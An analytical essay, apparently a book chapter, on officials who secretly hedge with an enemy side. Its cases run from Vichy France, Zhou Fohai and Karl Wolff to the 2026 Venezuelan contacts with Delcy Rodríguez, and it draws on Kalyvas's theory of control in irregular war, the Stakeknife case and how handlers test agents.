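The American historian Robert Paxton did most to discredit the claim that Vichy had played a double game, in *Vichy France: Old Guard and New Order* (1972). He used captured German records, which showed that Vichy's leaders repeatedly asked for a closer partnership that Hitler didn't much want. In his view, the contacts with London were minor and did not change Vichy's policy.

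German records alone could not show whether Vichy played a double game, because a successful one would have fooled the Germans who wrote them. Vichy's own actions are stronger evidence. It issued its first anti-Jewish statute in October 1940 on its own initiative, which a government only pretending to collaborate would have had no reason to do.

Pétain's defenders reply that about three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, compared with about a quarter in the Netherlands, which had no such government. But French police carried out many of the arrests, and Jews in France had more places to hide, neutral borders to cross and, for a time, an Italian occupation zone whose commanders obstructed deportations. Even if Vichy deserves some credit for the difference, protecting citizens from the Germans would not show that it was secretly working for Germany's enemies.

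### Services that could be proved

Other French officials could show that they had really helped the Resistance. René Bousquet had run the Vichy police in 1942 and 1943 and organised the mass arrest of Jews in Paris in July 1942. In 1949 the High Court acquitted him of treason. It sentenced him to five years' loss of civic rights for serving Vichy, but lifted the penalty at once because of his services to the Resistance. He later had a successful career in business.

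Maurice Papon, a senior official in Bordeaux, had sheltered a member of the Resistance and passed on information. He kept his career after the liberation and eventually became a government minister. When newspapers published documents about his part in deporting Jews, he asked a panel of former resisters to judge his record. In 1981 they accepted that he had worked with the Resistance from 1943, but concluded that he should have resigned in July 1942.

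The hedges had protected both men from the charge of treason, which mattered most to French courts in the 1940s, but they were little use against the charge of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors brought that charge against Bousquet in 1991, and a gunman killed him before his trial. A Bordeaux court convicted Papon in 1998 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. By then almost everyone who could have vouched for him was dead, and relatives of the people he had helped to deport were in court.

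Blasco Lanza d'Ajeta, who carried Badoglio's message to Lisbon in August 1943, had better evidence than any of these Frenchmen. He had been a close aide to Mussolini's foreign minister, Count Ciano, and after the war the Italian foreign ministry's purge commission ruled against him. In 1946 he appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, with a printed collection of documents about his mission. Historians can compare his version with the telegrams that Churchill and Eden sent at the time, before anyone knew there would be a purge.

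These telegrams prove that he went to Lisbon and gave away German positions, but not that he had opposed Fascism while he worked for Ciano. His own minister sent him, so he could claim credit for courage and discretion but not for the decision to change sides.

### Zhou Fohai

Zhou Fohai's case is harder to explain, because he had done real services for the winning side, which had made use of him, and he had a powerful sponsor. Zhou was finance minister in the government that Japan set up at Nanjing in 1940 under Wang Jingwei. From about 1943 he was also in secret contact with Dai Li, the intelligence chief of Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government in Chongqing, and had a radio link to Dai Li's agents. Dai Li reportedly had Zhou's mother in custody, so Zhou may have acted partly under duress.

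When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Chiang's armies were hundreds of miles from Shanghai. Chiang feared that the Communists would get there first, so he gave Zhou, by then the city's mayor, a command to keep order until Nationalist troops arrived. Zhou served the winning side for a few weeks. At the end of September, after the troops had arrived, Dai Li took him to Chongqing, where he lived in comfortable detention.

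Dai Li died in a plane crash in March 1946. That autumn a court in Nanjing tried Zhou as a traitor. He argued that he had first dealt with Japan for China's benefit and had later worked with Chongqing against Japan. The court sentenced him to death in November. In March 1947 Chiang commuted the sentence to life imprisonment, citing Zhou's help in holding the Shanghai region. Zhou died in prison eleven months later.

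Dai Li might not have saved Zhou even if he had survived the plane crash. Millions of Chinese had suffered under the occupation, and Chiang's government was already unpopular in the cities it had recovered. Pardoning Nanjing's best-known surviving minister would have made it more unpopular, and Chiang no longer needed anything from him. Zhou's hedge did spare him execution, though. A firing squad had shot Chen Gongbo, who succeeded Wang as head of the Nanjing government, in June 1946.

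### Wolff and Schellenberg

Karl Wolff, the SS general who arranged the surrender in Italy, was luckier at first. The Allies held him as a witness at Nuremberg but did not charge him, and Americans who had negotiated with him spoke up for him. A German court in Hamburg sentenced him to prison for his role in the SS but counted his time in custody, and he was free by 1949. The historian Kerstin von Lingen argues in *Allen Dulles, the OSS, and Nazi War Criminals* (2013) that Dulles and his colleagues shielded Wolff and other Germans involved in the talks.

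A court in Munich convicted him in 1964 of complicity in the murder of about 300,000 Jews and sentenced him to fifteen years. The evidence included his August 1942 letter thanking a railway official for providing trains to the Treblinka death camp. The authorities released him early because of poor health.

The surrender talks couldn't help him much in Munich, because the Americans had promised him nothing in writing and West German judges had no obligation to him. He had also written his letter two and a half years before he first met Dulles.

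Walter Schellenberg, Himmler's foreign intelligence chief, was in Sweden when the war ended. The Swedes handed him over to the Allies, who interrogated him at length and used him as a witness. In 1949 an American tribunal at Nuremberg sentenced him to six years in prison, partly for his service's role in the killing of Soviet prisoners. The judges counted his late efforts to free concentration camp inmates in his favour. He was released by the end of 1950 because he was too ill to serve the rest of his sentence, and he died in 1952.

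Ernst Kaltenbrunner also looked for a way to reach the Allies in 1945, but they hanged him in October 1946. He had run the security police and had no freed prisoners to speak for him. The comparison with Schellenberg is only rough, because Kaltenbrunner was more senior and more deeply involved in mass murder.

### What the trials leave out

A defendant who faces execution has a strong reason to claim falsely that he was hedging, and he can often find facts to support the claim. At some point, most officials in an occupied country meet someone from the other side, ignore an order or let a prisoner go. Years later, a defendant can present these acts as parts of a plan.

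The people who dealt with the official may be just as unreliable, because they may want to deny or play down the contact. In 1945 the British had to work with de Gaulle and would not have wanted to admit to a pact with Pétain. Dulles told Washington that he had merely listened to Wolff. An intelligence service may also refuse to confirm a true story because doing so would expose other people, or because the official's crimes have become embarrassing.

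Most officials whom the incumbent caught left no account of their motives. Carl Langbehn, who may have travelled to Switzerland on Himmler's behalf, never had a chance to say who had sent him. Some of those executed after the war did leave an account. Pierre Laval, Pétain's prime minister, wrote a defence of himself in his cell before a firing squad shot him in October 1945, and his family published it. Survivors like Schellenberg had years to answer questions and revise their stories, so historians know far more about their motives than about Langbehn's.

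### Contacts in Caracas and Doha

The Venezuelan case has no archive yet. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous sources and from officials who are still in power.

American contacts with Maduro's circle began long before his capture. In AP's *US talks secretly to Venezuela socialist boss* (2019), a senior official in the first Trump administration described a secret meeting in Caracas between Diosdado Cabello, Venezuela's second most powerful man, and someone close to the administration. The official said members of Maduro's inner circle wanted guarantees against prosecution if they gave in to demands to remove him. Maduro responded on television, confirming months of contacts between senior officials and saying they had his "express and direct permission" (WOLA, 2019).

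If that was true, Cabello was an authorised negotiator. But Maduro would have had good reason to say it even if Cabello had gone behind his back, because otherwise he would have had to admit that he had lost control of his most feared subordinate. Saying it also gave Cabello excellent cover for any later contact.

By 2025 the main channel ran through Qatar. *In Qatar-mediated talks, Machado was not part of US plan* (Velez, 2026) reports that this channel had a legitimate purpose. Qatar mediated at the request of both governments, and under President Biden the talks had dealt with prisoner exchanges and detained Americans. Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president, visited Qatar several times in 2024 and met the prime minister. A Qatari source told Velez that Rodríguez was also involved in contacts with the United States through Doha in 2025, and that the talks covered a possible transfer of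 power.

Dnevnik.hr's *Veliko otriće o tajnim sastancima u Dohi, Madura navodno izdala bliska osoba*, a Croatian summary of reporting by the Telegraph, describes two proposals that reached the White House through Richard Grenell, one of Trump's envoys:

- **April 2025:** Maduro would resign but stay in Venezuela, American companies would get access to its oil, and the United States would drop its criminal charges against him. Rodríguez would take over.
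- **September 2025:** Rodríguez would lead a transitional government, and Maduro would go into exile in Qatar or Turkey.

The Americans rejected both. Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected to the first because he wanted a change of regime, and the second would have left the same people in charge. In October officials in Doha were again discussing a Venezuela without Maduro. Rodríguez and her brother Jorge, the president of the National Assembly, led the Venezuelan side, and Maduro did not take part.

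He may have known about the talks despite his absence. He might well have authorised his vice president to explore the April plan, which would have let him stay at home without facing trial. What Grenell was proposing is also uncertain. La Nación's *Mauricio Claver-Carone, el influyente lobista que asesoró a Trump sobre Venezuela* quotes the New Yorker writer Jon Lee Anderson as saying that Grenell reportedly favoured leaving Maduro in power in return for oil concessions. Grenell may have changed his mind, or each side may have heard the version it preferred.

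### The promise the Guardian reported

Later in January 2026, after Maduro's capture, the Guardian reported that the Rodríguez siblings had secretly assured American and Qatari officials, through intermediaries, that they would cooperate with Washington once Maduro was gone, according to the Miami Herald's summary of the article. The Guardian cited four sources involved in the discussions at a high level. Maduro is much less likely to have authorised these assurances.

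The contacts began in autumn 2025, according to the summary in Latin Times, and continued after a November phone call in which Trump urged Maduro to leave and Maduro refused. One source quoted Rodríguez as saying, "I'll work with whatever is the aftermath." The siblings also indicated that they would welcome Maduro's removal, but all the sources said the siblings had not agreed to help bring it about.

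If this is accurate, Rodríguez's hedging was unusually cautious. She gave away no troop positions and freed no prisoners. If Maduro had found out, she could have said she was keeping the Americans talking, which was part of her job. The Americans did not need her to prove her good faith in advance, because they planned to use their own soldiers and could test her promise the day after.

According to Reuters' *US talks with hardline Venezuelan minister Cabello began months before raid* (2026), Trump's officials had separate contacts with Cabello, directly and through intermediaries, from early in the administration until the last weeks before the raid. The two sides discussed American sanctions against him and the drug-trafficking indictment that names both him and Maduro. American officials also warned him not to use the security services and armed party supporters he oversaw against the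 opposition.

Reuters could not establish whether they had discussed who would govern Venezuela. Listening to a threat isn't necessarily hedging, and Cabello may have told Maduro about every call. But the soldiers who took Maduro did not take Cabello, even though the United States was offering a $25 million reward for him.

### The capture and the denials

American forces seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January. Trump claimed the same day that Rodríguez had agreed to work with Washington. She replied in a televised address that Maduro was the country's only president (Business Today, *'Only one president in this country'*, 2026). She also demanded his release (Fortune, 2026). The Supreme Court made her acting president, and she took the oath on 5 January. Soon afterwards, according to The Jerusalem Post, she had a call with Trump that she described as long, productive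 and courteous.

Her government's response to the Guardian was to post a picture of the headline with a red "fake" label on it, without disputing any particular detail. Fuller denials followed:

- **April:** CiberCuba's *Presidente de la Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela asegura que no hubo traición* (2026) summarises an interview that Jorge Rodríguez gave to El País. He said he was sure that no political or military leader had betrayed Maduro. His sister had worked with Maduro until eight o'clock on the evening before the raid, he himself had spoken to him at ten, and Cabello had been in constant touch.
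- **July:** Delcy Rodríguez said in an interview that the raid had surprised her on the island of Margarita, just before she went to bed. There had been no arrangement and no prior knowledge, she said, according to Noticias RCN's *Delcy Rodríguez niega pacto con EE.UU. por captura de Maduro*.
- **November:** She again explained why she had been on Margarita that night, and why she had avoided another confrontation with the United States, as SinEmbargo's *Delcy Rodríguez habla del secuestro de Nicolás Maduro* (2026) reports.

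Jorge Rodríguez's evidence is weak, because an official who was hedging would also have kept working with his president until the last evening. He also argued that if there had been a betrayal, everyone would know by now. But he said this only a hundred days after the raid, and historians still disagree about what Himmler knew in 1943.

The July interview isn't a much better test. Misión Verdad's *Venezuela’s Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) points out that Rodríguez recorded it in mid-June, a month before the broadcast, and that the interviewer, Javier Negre, became notorious in 2016 for fabricating an interview.

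Maduro's son gave more useful testimony. In Sputnik Türkiye's *Maduro'nun alıkonulduğu gece oğlu yaşananları anlattı* (2026), he says he contacted both siblings after the attack began, and neither knew where his father was. He told his wife he thought his father was dead. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the son still has to live under Rodríguez's government, but he has less reason than most people to protect anyone who betrayed his father.

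All of this makes it less likely that the siblings knew about the raid in advance. It has almost no bearing on what the Guardian reported, because someone can promise to cooperate after a president's fall without knowing when or how he will fall. Rodríguez could make such a promise and still truthfully say that she had no arrangement about the capture. Most of her denials answer the more serious accusation, that she handed Maduro over.

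Some people do make that accusation. Dnevnik.hr quotes Francisco Santos, a former vice president of Colombia, as saying he was absolutely certain of it, and CiberCuba cites a former investigator for the US Drug Enforcement Administration who agrees. Neither account includes evidence that others could check. According to Velez, the Americans did not tell even the Qatari mediators about the operation beforehand. CiberCuba puts the death toll at more than 120, which would be high for a staged handover, though a handover could have gone wrong, or its planners might not have told the guards.

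Further details of a Qatar meeting came out in October but added little. NTN24's *Detalles de la REUNIÓN ENTRE DELCY Y ENVIADOS DE EE. UU* (2026), which calls Rodríguez a tyrant, cites a journalist who said that she had travelled there with her brother to meet American envoys before the capture.

### Cooperation since January

Rodríguez has behaved since January much as the Guardian's sources said she would. She opened the nationalised oil industry to private companies, restored diplomatic relations with the United States in March and received the director of the CIA, according to La Opinión's *Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones*, which summarises Anderson's profile of her. Semana's *Donald Trump se reunió con Delcy Rodríguez en un hermético encuentro* (2026) reports that she met Trump in New York in September, their first meeting since the capture.

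She has done little for Maduro in public. Sovereign Media's *Venezuela*, a left-wing commentary that accuses her of abandoning him, says her government asked the State Department to support her immunity as head of state in a civil lawsuit in Florida, but made no such request for Maduro in his criminal case. American prosecutors called this a "devastating silence". But Velez reports that Venezuela is paying for the couple's defence, with Washington's permission.

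None of this proves an earlier promise. The United States had just shown that it could seize a Venezuelan president in his own capital, and it threatened further military action if his successor did not respect its interests. A vice president who had never spoken to an American might have done the same things. Orinoco Tribune's *Spanish Journalist Ignacio Ramonet Meets Delcy Rodríguez* cites the Venezuelan analyst William Serafino, who rejects the theories of betrayal and describes the relationship as unequal joint government under coercion.

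It is also unclear how much her hedge, if it was one, helped her. As vice president, she was first in line to replace Maduro. The assurances may have persuaded the Americans not to insist on someone else, and Dnevnik.hr reports that intermediaries had been telling them how helpful she would be to energy investors. But the Americans may have preferred her simply because she was already in office.

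### Who gains from which story

A former senior adviser to Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, told Anderson that Rodríguez was Venezuela's Pétain. But Rodríguez and Pétain understandably told opposite stories about their secret contacts.

| Speaker | Story | What the speaker gains if people believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Pétain's defenders, 1945 | He was secretly working with the British | His life and reputation |
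| The British government, 1945 | It had no agreement with him | Better relations with de Gaulle |
| Rodríguez, 2026 | She had no arrangement with Washington | The loyalty of Maduro's party and the security forces |
| Trump, 3 January 2026 | She had agreed to cooperate | The appearance of control over Venezuela |
| The Guardian's sources | She promised to cooperate but did not help remove Maduro | Credit for the mediators, and a milder charge against the siblings |

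The last row is partly a guess because the sources are anonymous. Their account suits Rodríguez well, though it may still be true. It makes her look dependable in Washington and damages her less in Caracas than a story in which she gave away Maduro's location would.

Her denials should change an observer's mind very little. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she made the promise. If she didn't, she would certainly deny it, and if she did, she would still deny it 98 percent of the time. Hearing her deny it then lowers the probability to 49.5 percent.

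A defendant's claim to have hedged deserves only slightly more weight. Suppose one in ten accused officials really hedged, 90 percent of those would say so in court, and 60 percent of the others would invent a hedge. Then about 14 percent of the defendants who claim to have hedged are telling the truth. Evidence from before the outcome, such as the British telegrams about d'Ajeta, can raise this figure far more than anything a defendant says in court.

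Rodríguez's incentives could reverse if a future Venezuelan government put her on trial for her years with Maduro. The promise she now denies would become her best defence, and she might remember it as larger than it was. Some evidence could appear sooner. Maduro is due to stand trial in New York next year, according to Infobae's *Maduro estudia religión y se acerca al judaísmo tras las rejas* (2026). Alex Saab, a Maduro ally whom her government handed over to the Americans in May, has pleaded guilty and promised to cooperate against Venezuelan officials whom prosecutors have not named.

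### Why some hedgers did better than others

Officials who hedged earlier did not reliably fare better. Zhou, who was helping Chongqing two years before Japan surrendered, died in prison, while Wolff, who met Dulles eight weeks before the German surrender in Italy, was free by 1949.

Whether the winner still needed the official seems to have mattered more. Chiang protected Zhou while he needed someone to hold Shanghai. The Americans still need people who can keep Venezuela quiet and its oil flowing. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Cabello, whom the Americans had indicted, was still running much of the country's repressive apparatus in July 2026. María Corina Machado, the opposition leader, had a better claim to American gratitude because she had openly supported American intervention. But Rodríguez and Cabello controlled the ministries and the police, and Machado had no part in the plans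 that the two governments discussed in Doha.

The official also needed a judge who cared about the hedge. Dulles could speak for Wolff to the Allied authorities, but not very effectively to a Munich court fifteen years later. Papon's help to the Resistance likewise did not excuse him in the eyes of the families of people he had helped to deport. A hedger keeps working for the incumbent, and that work may include crimes that secret help to the other side cannot excuse.

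Defendants fared slightly better when the help they had given could be verified. Schellenberg's judges could credit him for prisoners who were still alive, and Bousquet's could hear from resisters he had helped. Pétain's defenders could cite only a disputed conversation and some ambiguous telegrams. But the government that condemned Zhou knew full well about his services.

These cases are a poor guide to how often hedging works. They are famous because they ended in a trial or a presidency, while an official who hedged and then retired quietly on a pension would have had no reason to tell anyone. Rodríguez and Cabello can't yet be counted as successes, since Zhou was also in favour at first, for several weeks after the Japanese surrender.

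## Insurgencies: double agents and officials who serve both sides

Most of the officials in the wartime cases expected power to change hands once, but in an irregular war, where small bands fight without front lines, it can change hands every evening. Kalyvas (2006), in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, cites research on Long An, a province near Saigon, where peasants under French rule could tell which side was stronger by where people slept. The Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, slept in the villages, while the village councillors slept in the outposts with the soldiers.

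An insurgency makes hedging easier. The rebels come to an official's door, so he doesn't have to find an envoy in a neutral city such as Lisbon. Either side may be back next week, so a favour to either may help him later. Both sides also struggle to know who is helping whom. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made contact with the enemy. Rebels have trouble spotting enemies in their own ranks, and by 1983 Afghanistan's communist government had placed 1,300 agents in rebel units.

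### How control shapes collaboration

Kalyvas's theory starts from control, meaning how far one side can keep its rival out of a place. If government troops and administrators can move safely day and night, the government has full control, and the same standard applies to rebels. He argues that people mostly collaborate with whoever controls where they live, whatever they thought of the two sides before the war.

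Fear is only part of the reason people help the side in control. That side can also protect its helpers from the other side's revenge, keep track of strangers, provide services and look like the eventual winner. In February 1949 a British military attaché reported that Greek villagers were surly for a few days after government troops retook their villages from communist rebels, then became helpful once they realised the troops meant to stay. A Taliban fighter who changed sides in 2001 told a reporter, "I am joining the Northern Alliance because they are stronger now."

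The causation could run the other way, since an army that people like can more easily take their villages. Kalyvas accepts that this happens, especially early in a war. His best evidence that control also leads to cooperation comes from South Vietnam, where the government forced peasants out of rebel areas and into camps. Many resented this so much that they came to sympathise with the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Most still cooperated with the government, and the Viet Cong sometimes bombed the camps.

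### Who informs on whom

Control also affects whether people dare to denounce their neighbours. A villager who informs on someone makes enemies of that person's family. If the other side's men can reach the village at night, the family can denounce him to them in return. He is safe only if the side he informs to is strong enough to protect him.

The table shows how this works in an invented village of 200 adults, from the point of view of an army trying to catch people who help its rival.

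| The army's control | People helping the rival | Share whom neighbours denounce | People the army arrests or kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | Nearly all | 0 |
| Dominant but incomplete | 20 | Half | 10 |
| Evenly contested | 80 | None | 0 |

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones: two where one side or the other has total control, two where one side or the other has dominant but incomplete control, and an evenly contested zone in the middle. He expects selective violence, which targets particular people for what they have done, to come mainly from a side with dominant but incomplete control, because under total control there is nobody to denounce and in an evenly contested village nobody dares to denounce anyone. He therefore predicts almost no selective violence in the middle zone, though one might expect it to be the bloodiest. Indiscriminate violence, such as shelling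 a whole village, should come from a side that has little control there and so doesn't know whom to target.

In his theory, people also have the most reason to hedge or sit on the fence in the middle zone, because each side has a real chance of prevailing and neighbours keep quiet about what they see. Hedging is worthwhile in the expected-value model under the same conditions. The risk of detection rises where one side is dominant, because neighbours start talking, and where that side's control is total, a hedger has no rival side to deal with.

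Local officials find it harder to hedge than farmers do. Everyone knows who the village chief is, and he may be very reluctant to depend on the rebels' local representative. Kalyvas notes that on the Philippine island of Leyte during the Japanese occupation, the winners of the last election had to serve the Japanese, while the guerrillas recruited from the losing faction. A mayor who wanted to hedge therefore had to approach people who wanted his job.

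Armed villagers seem to hedge less than the theory might suggest. Kalyvas looked for cases of pro-government militiamen who secretly helped rebels and found surprisingly few, though he may have missed some. In Mozambique some militiamen fed the guerrillas, gave them information and occasionally handed over guns. In Algeria a Berber village took weapons from the French and joined the rebels. Such cases may be rare partly because armies take precautions. In Guatemala the army did not arm militiamen until they and the guerrillas had killed enough of each other to make a secret deal unlikely.

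### Testing the theory in Greece

Kalyvas tested his predictions in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the first part of the Greek civil war, which began in 1943 under German occupation. Communist-led partisans fought the Germans and the Greek units that served them. He studied 61 villages and worked out who controlled each one in successive periods between September 1943 and September 1944, and who killed whom. He drew on about 200 interviews and a judicial archive that earlier researchers had not used.

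The villages suffered roughly 700 killings, about half of them selective. As he had predicted, selective killings clustered where one side was dominant but not fully in control, and were rare in contested villages. He also looked for other causes, such as local feuds, in the villages that did not fit the prediction.

This is good evidence about killing but only indirect evidence about hedging. A village with few killings could be one where many people had arrangements with both sides or one where most people kept out of the conflict. Kalyvas also had to judge control partly from the memories of elderly villagers, who knew where the killings had taken place.

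A later test avoided that problem by using the Hamlet Evaluation System, the American military's regular ratings of security in South Vietnamese hamlets. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reports that selective violence by the Viet Cong was again most common in hamlets they mostly but not fully controlled. American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling was heaviest in hamlets under total Viet Cong control.

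Other studies fit the theory less well:

- **Colombia:** Gonzalo Vargas studied Barrancabermeja, a city where paramilitaries were driving out left-wing guerrillas. The paramilitaries could pick out individual targets even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, because they got their information mainly from guerrilla defectors, not from residents.
- **Israel and the Palestinian territories:** Ravi Bhavnani and two colleagues found that Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to the great difference in power between the two sides and to the split between Fatah and Hamas.
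- **Vietnam:** Rex Douglass found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested and partly rebel-controlled areas, where informers should have been too frightened to talk.

A contested area may therefore be much less safe for a hedger than Kalyvas's original model implies. Even if his neighbours keep quiet, the rebel who collected his taxes can name him to the government after defecting or under interrogation. One well-informed defector is more dangerous to him than many gossiping neighbours. A rich state can also pay for information, tap telephones and threaten whole communities.

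### Village officials in South Vietnam

By the 1960s many South Vietnamese village officials worked in their villages by day and slept in a guarded district town. Some made arrangements with the Viet Cong that American advisers called "accommodation". The commander of a small militia post kept his men inside after dark and made little effort to find the rebel tax collector. In return, the guerrillas left the post alone. The two sides didn't need to sign anything or even meet, since each could see whether the other was keeping the bargain.

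People who hedged usually did so through inaction, but some also paid money or gave warnings. Rubber planters and bus owners paid taxes to the Viet Cong to keep working, and officials who knew about it didn't report it. Some officials warned the rebels of coming operations. Kalyvas cites David Elliott's research on the Mekong Delta, which describes how, once the Viet Cong had neutralised the posts, intelligence stopped coming in, larger government units no longer knew where to go, and the remaining government agents were in greater danger.

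Much of what researchers know about this comes from the rebels' side. Elliott drew on about 400 interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors in one Delta province. Jeffrey Race, a former American army officer, interviewed officials and former communists for *War Comes to Long An* (1972) and compared their accounts with captured documents. Defectors had little reason to protect a militia commander who had deliberately ignored Viet Cong activity, though they might exaggerate to please an interrogator.

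Not all of these bargains were hedges. A commander who let a tax collector pass might have expected his own government to win the war and only wanted to survive the night. He would have been hedging if he also hoped that the Viet Cong would remember his help if they took power. The two motives produce the same behaviour, and many officials probably had both. In 1970 the CIA estimated that about 30,000 communist agents worked in the South Vietnamese government and armed forces. It would have been very difficult to tell the committed agents in that total from clerks who had passed on a document or two to protect themselves.

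### Afghan officials and the Taliban

Afghan officials made similar arrangements before 2021, many of them hardly secret. Ashley Jackson interviewed more than 150 people for *Life under the Taliban Shadow Government* (2018), including officials, aid workers and members of the Taliban. In areas under Taliban influence, the government still paid teachers and health workers, but the Taliban checked whether they turned up and had a say in what schools taught. In some provinces the Taliban also collected electricity payments from the state company's customers. Education and health officials had to deal with the Taliban to keep schools and clinics open.

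An official whose superiors knew about and approved his contacts with insurgents was closer to an authorised negotiator than to a hedger. But those contacts also gave him excellent cover for a private conversation. A provincial education director who met the local Taliban commander about a school could ask in the same meeting what would happen to his own family if Kabul fell.

In *Warlord, Inc.* (2010), investigators for a US House committee examined a $2.16 billion trucking contract that supplied American bases. They found that the contractors paid local strongmen for protection on the roads, and that these payments were a significant potential source of money for the Taliban. Some strongmen held official posts or had relatives who did. These men could profit from the government, the Americans and the insurgents at once, so they may have wanted the war to continue more than they wanted insurance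 for when it ended.

Later deals look more like hedging. After the Afghan army collapsed in August 2021, officers and officials told The Washington Post that the Taliban had begun making offers to junior officials in rural areas early in 2020. The deals were often described as ceasefires, but the Taliban were paying government forces to hand over their weapons. These sources had a motive to blame a humiliating defeat on treachery by lower ranks, but the timing makes sense. The United States had agreed in February 2020 to withdraw its troops, and district governors could see that the Taliban's chances had improved.

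### Pham Ngoc Thao

Pham Ngoc Thao's superiors in Saigon thought he was a loyal colonel, and the IRA thought the British agent Stakeknife was a loyal member. Journalists often call both men double agents, but neither was one in the strict sense, because the side he deceived did not think he was its spy.

Thao came from a Catholic family in southern Vietnam and fought with the Vietminh against the French. When the country was divided in 1954, he stayed in the South. His family knew Ngo Dinh Thuc, a Catholic bishop whose brother, Ngo Dinh Diem, ruled South Vietnam. With the bishop's backing, Thao joined Diem's government. He ran Kien Hoa, one of the most rebellious provinces in the Delta, and it became noticeably quieter while he was there. Americans took this as a sign of talent, but the Viet Cong may have held back to help his career.

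He also promoted the Strategic Hamlet Program, which moved peasants into fortified settlements. According to later accounts, he pushed for it to go faster than the government could manage in order to anger the peasants. He plotted against Diem in 1963 and helped lead a failed coup against another Saigon government in February 1965. A military court sentenced him to death in his absence. Government agents caught him that July, and he died in custody. After the communists won, they honoured him as a hero and reburied him in a cemetery for martyrs.

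Thao was most likely committed to the communists from the start. He had fought for them before he served Diem, and his brother was North Vietnam's ambassador to East Germany. He began his work in Saigon when Diem looked secure, so he wasn't protecting himself from an approaching defeat. He also kept joining coups, a conspicuous risk that a hedger would have avoided.

Thao's ambition complicates this, because the coups that helped the communists by keeping Saigon in turmoil could also have given him power of his own. Much of the case for his lifelong commitment comes from former comrades and from a government that was glad to claim such a daring spy. That government had little reason to ask whether he had sometimes acted for himself.

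### Stakeknife

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had an Internal Security Unit that hunted informers. One of the unit's leading members was a British Army agent codenamed Stakeknife. The press has long identified him as Freddie Scappaticci, who died in 2023. The British government would still neither confirm nor deny this when Operation Kenova, a nine-year police investigation, published its final report in December 2025.

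The Army recruited Stakeknife in the late 1970s. Black writes in *Kenova report reveals Stakeknife was taken on holiday while wanted by police* that the Kenova report links his motive to a risk of prosecution or a desire for money. His military file later recorded other reasons for continuing, such as wanting the conflict to end, disliking the IRA's leaders and protecting his family.

The Police Service of Northern Ireland's statement *Chief Constable Jon Boutcher comments publication Operation Kenova final report* lists the main findings. Stakeknife met his handlers about once a week for over a decade. Investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports from him, including at least 377 from one eighteen-month period, or nearly five a week. The Army set up a special unit for him called the Rat Hole, paid him tens of thousands of pounds, and helped him buy property. His handlers twice flew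 him out on military aircraft for a holiday when police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment.

Some of his reports disclosed his part in abducting and interrogating suspected agents whom the IRA then murdered. Operation Kenova's *Final Report* states that investigators sent prosecutors files implicating him in 14 murders and 15 abductions. It also found that the authorities repeatedly failed to act on his reports, apparently because they put protecting him above saving the victims. Military claims that he had saved hundreds of lives were exaggerated, according to JURIST's *UK top spy in IRA probably cost more lives than he saved* (2024), which summarises Kenova's interim report.

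Stakeknife doesn't fit the definition of a hedger well. If he faced prosecution, the Army had leverage over him from the beginning, and if he wanted money, he was selling information. The wish to protect his family sounds more like insurance, and so does his reluctance by the early 1990s, when he was losing influence in the IRA. But a hedger gives the other side as little as he can while keeping its goodwill, whereas Stakeknife gave the British thousands of reports and took instructions from them on what to find out.

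His career is an example of an unusually credible promise. The Army paid him while he was working for it, shielded him from arrest and, in the mid-2000s, resettled him in Great Britain with a detached house and a car. British agencies had good reason to keep their word, because they wanted to recruit other agents. They give the same reason for refusing to name him. Chief Constable Boutcher, who led Kenova before Livingstone, considers this "bordering on farce" and notes that the agencies failed to protect other agents who had risked their lives.

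### How handlers test an agent

A handler usually begins by asking questions he already knows the answers to, as Brigadier Strong could do with Castellano in Lisbon. He compares the agent's reports with intercepted messages and what other agents say. He can set a task with a visible result, such as photographing a document, or give the agent a false detail that no one else has and see whether the enemy acts on it. Frequent meetings also help, because a liar has to stay consistent with everything he said before.

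These methods are better at catching people who invent things than at catching agents whom the enemy controls. In December 2009 Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, visited a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. Jordanian and American intelligence officers thought he was their spy inside al-Qaeda. Joby Warrick recounts in *The Triple Agent* (2011) that Balawi had sent, as bait, medical details about the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri that matched what the CIA knew. Balawi blew himself up at the base, killing seven Americans who worked for the CIA.

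Balawi was a double agent in the strict sense. Officials who hedge can be harder to test, because they tell each side part of the truth. An official who warns the rebels of one raid and leads the next would pass the rebels' check on the first raid and fail their check on the second, and both results would be accurate.

Using an agent's information can also expose him. According to JURIST, Kenova's interim report points out that an agent inevitably falls under suspicion if the side he reports to acts on his information too often. In the late 1980s the Army stopped sharing Stakeknife's reports with the police for a time, because it suspected the police had used one to identify a murder suspect. An official who hedges by warning rebels about raids depends on them to show the same restraint. If they move their camp before every raid, someone in his office will eventually draw up a list of who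 knew about the raids in advance.

### The cost of suspecting everyone

Fear of agents can damage an organisation more than the agents do. In 1958 a French intelligence officer in Algeria, Captain Paul-Alain Léger, let captured rebels see false evidence that their comrades were working for France, then released the captives. The rebel commander Colonel Amirouche tortured suspects, who named others, and his men killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of their own side. Many of the dead were students and other educated recruits, whom the rebellion badly needed. In the Philippines, Kalyvas notes, communist rebels killed hundreds of their own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988 because they feared informers.

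A purge like this can also create hedgers. At a 20 percent detection risk, the official in the expected-value model stayed loyal because loyalty was worth −2 to him and hedging about −4.6. If the incumbent starts executing one loyal official in ten by mistake, while a hedger's total risk stays the same, the value of loyalty falls to −6.8 and hedging becomes the better choice. To deter hedging, an organisation needs to make the guilty much more likely to suffer than the innocent, and torture narrows that difference because innocent people confess too.

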